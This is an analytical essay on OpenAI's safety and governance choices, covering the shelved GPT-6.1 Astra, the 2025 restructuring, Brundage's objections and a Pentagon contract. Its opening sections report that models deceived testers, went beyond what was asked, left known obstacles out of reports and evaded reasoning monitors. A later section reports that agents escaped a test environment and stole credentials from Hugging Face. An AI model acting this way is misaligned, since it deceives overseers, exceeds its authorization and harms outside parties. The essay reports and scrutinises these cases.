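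In September OpenAI applied a rule that does not require evidence of actual harm or an imminent attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Because Astra reached that level, OpenAI had to use stronger safeguards. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned a broad release but would give only a limited group of testers the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

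On 28 September OpenAI went further and confirmed, after a Wall Street Journal report earlier that day, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's statement referred to "staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

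OpenAI cancelled a planned launch because of a model's behaviour in tests, which a company determined to "just keep shipping" would not have done. This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI didn't have the attitude Brundage feared. It doesn't prove that he misread the GPT-2 passage, because the two events are eighteen months apart and OpenAI may have grown more cautious as its models became more capable.

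The gap in releases was short. On 26 October, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. It covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company presents in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as its new frontier model for the hardest projects.

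It is hard to tell how much safer the new model is than the one OpenAI withheld. The company's summary, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), compares it with the original GPT-6 Astra instead. The new model did about as well on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting some of the bad results plainly, but thinks matching the old scores amounts to a decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI withheld one model partly for deception, then released another that reports its own difficulties less fully than its predecessor, so although the company clearly has a threshold for withholding models,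 an outsider would struggle to say where it is.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

Days after the Astra cancellation, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", and argued that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to keep its AI under control during testing. Robinson wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster.

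OpenAI had already endorsed part of this, since its 2025 page names nuclear power among the fields whose layered defences it draws on. Robinson and the company differ over what a failure means. In July OpenAI took an unexpected failure that it had caught and fixed as a sign that its method worked, while Robinson treats failures in testing as a reason to abandon the method. Trial and error can't work without some errors, so the disagreement depends largely on how bad the worst one could be. Spam sent with GPT-3 was not very harmful, but OpenAI's Critical rating suggests that a model that can break into well-protected systems on its own could do serious harm.

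A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Taken literally, that is a stricter standard than the one Brundage defended in March 2025, because it would limit what OpenAI builds as well as what it releases.

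## What did Brundage object to in OpenAI's restructuring, and what became of his objections?

In December 2024 Brundage objected to a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. He thought it left basic governance questions open and could produce an ordinary company with a rich charity beside it. OpenAI agreed to keep nonprofit control in May 2025. The structure it completed that October largely addresses his concerns about safety decisions, at least on paper, but does much less to address them for commercial decisions such as pricing.

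### The structure before the change

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. By 2019 it thought it would need around $10 billion to build AGI, far more than donors would give, so it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn profits only up to a cap, which ProMarket's *OpenAI abandons move to for-profit status after backlash* (2025) puts at 100 times the investment. Any profit beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

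OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity came before profit. Investors signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to its Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Altman told Congress in May 2023 that this unusual structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission, and that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI. Because the nonprofit is a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could also take action if its board neglected the mission.

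A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the business affects. But only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors over how they strike that balance, as Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, pointed out in an open letter. Most of the people who can enforce the public purpose would therefore make more money without it.

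### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for shares at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire staff to pursue charitable work in "sectors such as health care, education, and science".

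OpenAI argued for the restructuring mainly on financial grounds. It said that large companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined. Investors were willing to provide the money, it said, but wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI also complained that its board could not directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, and that the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the company. It said the plan would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history.

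This is a decent argument for changing how OpenAI pays its investors. It doesn't explain why the nonprofit had to give up control, because a nonprofit can choose a company's directors even if the company sells ordinary shares. Not For Private Gain makes the same point, noting that the investor complaints OpenAI had cited in court were about its unfamiliar capital structure and profit caps.

### What Brundage and Leike said

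Brundage responded within a day. The Decoder article *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) quotes only a few of his words and paraphrases the rest, so his exact emphasis is uncertain.

Brundage saw "red flags" in the restructuring proposal because it left important governance questions unanswered, such as how OpenAI would divide voting rights, which determine who can appoint and replace directors. OpenAI had promised the nonprofit shares without saying how many or whether they would carry special powers.

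Brundage also worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company". The Decoder doesn't explain his reasoning, but he was probably concerned that OpenAI could point to the nonprofit's grants as its contribution to the mission and run the business like any other. He argued that the original mission had to take priority in product decisions, such as those about pricing and safety measures. Both affect who benefits from AI and who bears its risks, and charitable grants don't make up for inadequate testing of a model.

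Finally, he criticised OpenAI for narrowing the mission to charity in health care, education and science. Leike, by then at Anthropic, made this complaint more bluntly, calling the charitable plans "much less ambitious" than making sure AGI benefits everyone and "not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI". He wanted the nonprofit to pay for AI governance projects, research on safety and alignment, and efforts to soften AI's effects on jobs.

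OpenAI could satisfy much of Leike's request by changing what the nonprofit funds, but that would not satisfy Brundage, who asked for the mission to govern the company itself.

Brundage said in 2019 that OpenAI's nonprofit status had helped draw him there, but that remark is not evidence that he already had reservations about the capped-profit company OpenAI created that year.

### Who changed OpenAI's mind

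In April 2025, *Not For Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, to stop the plan. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and ten former OpenAI employees, but not Brundage.

The letter's central argument is close to Brundage's worry about a well-funded nonprofit. The signatories argued that no sale price could make up for losing control, because money can't buy comparable influence over how a leading company develops AGI. They made a slightly theatrical comparison to a nuclear safety nonprofit selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

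On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but the for-profit company would still become a public benefit corporation and lose its profit caps. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general's offices. He argued that capped profits had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many.

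Most accounts give the attorneys general the main credit, and none of those cited here credits Brundage. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who signed the April letter, explained in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* how the two offices rejected the December plan. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, thought the letter was plausibly a major cause too. Altman denied that Elon Musk's lawsuit against the restructuring had played any part, but Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, plainly didn't believe him.

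The announcement did not answer Brundage's question about voting rights. Oreskovic asked whether the nonprofit would have shares with extra votes, or whether new investors could dilute its control. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that even with extra votes the nonprofit would have much less control than before, when it could manage the company directly. Stopping the release of a dangerous model through a shareholder vote would be slow.

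### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares these concessions with the December plan.

| Brundage's objection | Final terms | Met? (not Brundage's own verdict) |
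|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not explained voting rights | The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, as can two-thirds of shareholders, within limits | Mostly |
| OpenAI could become a "normal company" | The Foundation keeps its powers over directors and safety, but the PBC runs the business and investors' profits have no cap | Partly |
| The mission should come first in safety decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, and a Foundation committee can halt a release | Yes, on paper |
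| The mission should come first in pricing | Directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests | No, unless pricing counts as a safety matter |
| The mission was shrinking to ordinary charity | The PBC and the Foundation share the original mission, but the Foundation has no general right to govern AGI | Partly |

The safety terms are the biggest improvement on the December plan. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that, under the California agreement, the committee may not consider shareholder returns, competition or market timing. He doubted that anyone would follow this rule perfectly. He was still reasonably happy with the control rights, though furious about the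 money.

The weakness is that most of the people who exercise those rights also sit on the PBC's board. When the restructuring closed, the only Foundation director who did not was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The directors who serve on both boards must consider only the mission when they act for the Foundation, but must weigh it against profit in most PBC business. The Foundation also holds a warrant for extra shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this warrant would encourage the Foundation to favour speed when the public needed caution.

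Brundage got least on pricing. In remarks Mowshowitz quotes, the Midas Project, a group critical of the restructuring, warned that OpenAI might treat pricing, partnerships and even release dates as outside "safety and security". Shareholders' interests could then influence all of them. Not For Private Gain made a similar complaint about lobbying. Brundage's point was that the mission should govern price changes even though, as OpenAI could fairly reply, most have no obvious connection with safety.

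#### The Foundation's money

When the restructuring was completed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion, compared with the roughly $30 billion reportedly under discussion in January 2025. But the old nonprofit had a right to all profit above the caps, and that right would have been worth far more than the new stake if OpenAI succeeded on the scale it hoped for. Mowshowitz compares the deal to a mugger who demands all your money and settles for half, and he puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion.

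His estimate depends on OpenAI making enormous profits and on its raising the money to get there without lifting the caps for existing investors, which he thinks it could have done. One of his readers replied that no normal investor would have invested without serious changes to the company's governance. Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI hasn't published the details of the caps or the value of the warrant. A larger stake for the nonprofit wouldn't resolve Brundage's objection, because the nonprofit he worried about was already rich.

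#### The mission

OpenAI's charitable plans moved closer to what Leike had asked for. The Foundation committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", which Altman described as including technical safety, cybersecurity and economic effects. The PBC also had to adopt the OpenAI Charter, which promises, among other things, to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But that promise isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it doesn't legally bind the company.

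The nonprofit lost its authority over AGI itself. The old agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Microsoft's rights now run through 2032 and cover models OpenAI builds after reaching AGI. Not For Private Gain called the change a "poignant loss" but conceded that nonprofit ownership of AGI would be hard to reconcile with a stock market listing.

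OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024 is weaker evidence of a shrinking mission than it appears. A scholar of nonprofits noticed the change, writing in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. But the purpose in OpenAI's 2020 articles of incorporation, as *Not For Private Gain* quotes it, doesn't include the word either, so the deletion brought the tax form closer to the older legal wording.

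### The first year under the new structure

The best evidence that the safety committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had formally requested delays to model releases twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts this as compliance with the attorneys general's terms. Kolter did not make the dates or reasons clear, so some of the delays may have come before the restructuring.

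Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave testimony that would have worried Brundage in December 2024. Taylor described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole role. Still, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff for overseeing the company, although it had hired grantmaking staff. The Foundation also had no chief executive.

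OpenAI disclosed that in July its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, stealing credentials and copying private code. Earlier that month, agents had crashed one of OpenAI's internal servers. The company patched it and resumed the cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI has assigned the safety committee to oversee the investigation, but as of September nobody outside the company knew whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

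Not For Private Gain therefore rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety matters. That suspicion is reasonable, but the break-in can't prove it, because directors who consider only the mission can still misjudge a risk or never learn of it.

Two other matters could change the table's conclusions. The terms gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. By September it had not named one, and the two directors it had added, David Vélez and Robin Vince, both served on both boards and ran companies that were OpenAI customers. OpenAI is also reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation's power to appoint directors depends on a special class of stock, and Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that this power and the committee's rights will survive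 the listing. If they didn't, Brundage's question about voting rights would be unresolved again.

### The Pentagon agreement

Brundage said in 2026 that OpenAI had probably "caved" in its agreement to let the Pentagon use its models. Altman announced the agreement late on Friday 27 February, after the Pentagon had spent days attacking Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He said the Pentagon had accepted similar limits from OpenAI, Axios reported in *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026).

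Critics doubted that the limits were similar. A source told The Verge that the terms let the military use OpenAI's technology for anything "technically legal", according to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. The Verge added that the US government had stretched that phrase to cover sweeping surveillance programmes. Under those terms, a written ban on illegal surveillance would add little to existing law.

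Kate Waters, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied this in a statement to The Verge, whose article Techyes reproduces. She said the Pentagon had not asked for mass surveillance powers and could not use the system on Americans' data in a "bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* claims that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use of AI, including Anthropic's. It also says OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, which is OpenAI's best answer to the charge that it had "screwed Anthropic".

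Within days, Altman called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy". Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that OpenAI was renegotiating it to add explicit bans on domestic surveillance of Americans. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) that the two sides had agreed on changes after the backlash but had not yet formally signed them.

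The renegotiation supports Brundage's advice that employees should not take the first announcement on trust. It doesn't show that OpenAI knowingly gave in, or that it meant to hurt Anthropic. Haste would explain the weak wording just as well, and OpenAI called the agreement "rushed".

The contract also raises Brundage's 2024 question about which decisions the mission governs. When OpenAI's directors approve a military agreement, they may consider only the mission if it counts as a safety and security matter, but may also consider the revenue if it counts as ordinary business. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say whether the safety committee had reviewed the contract, and to publish the wording that defines the committee's powers.
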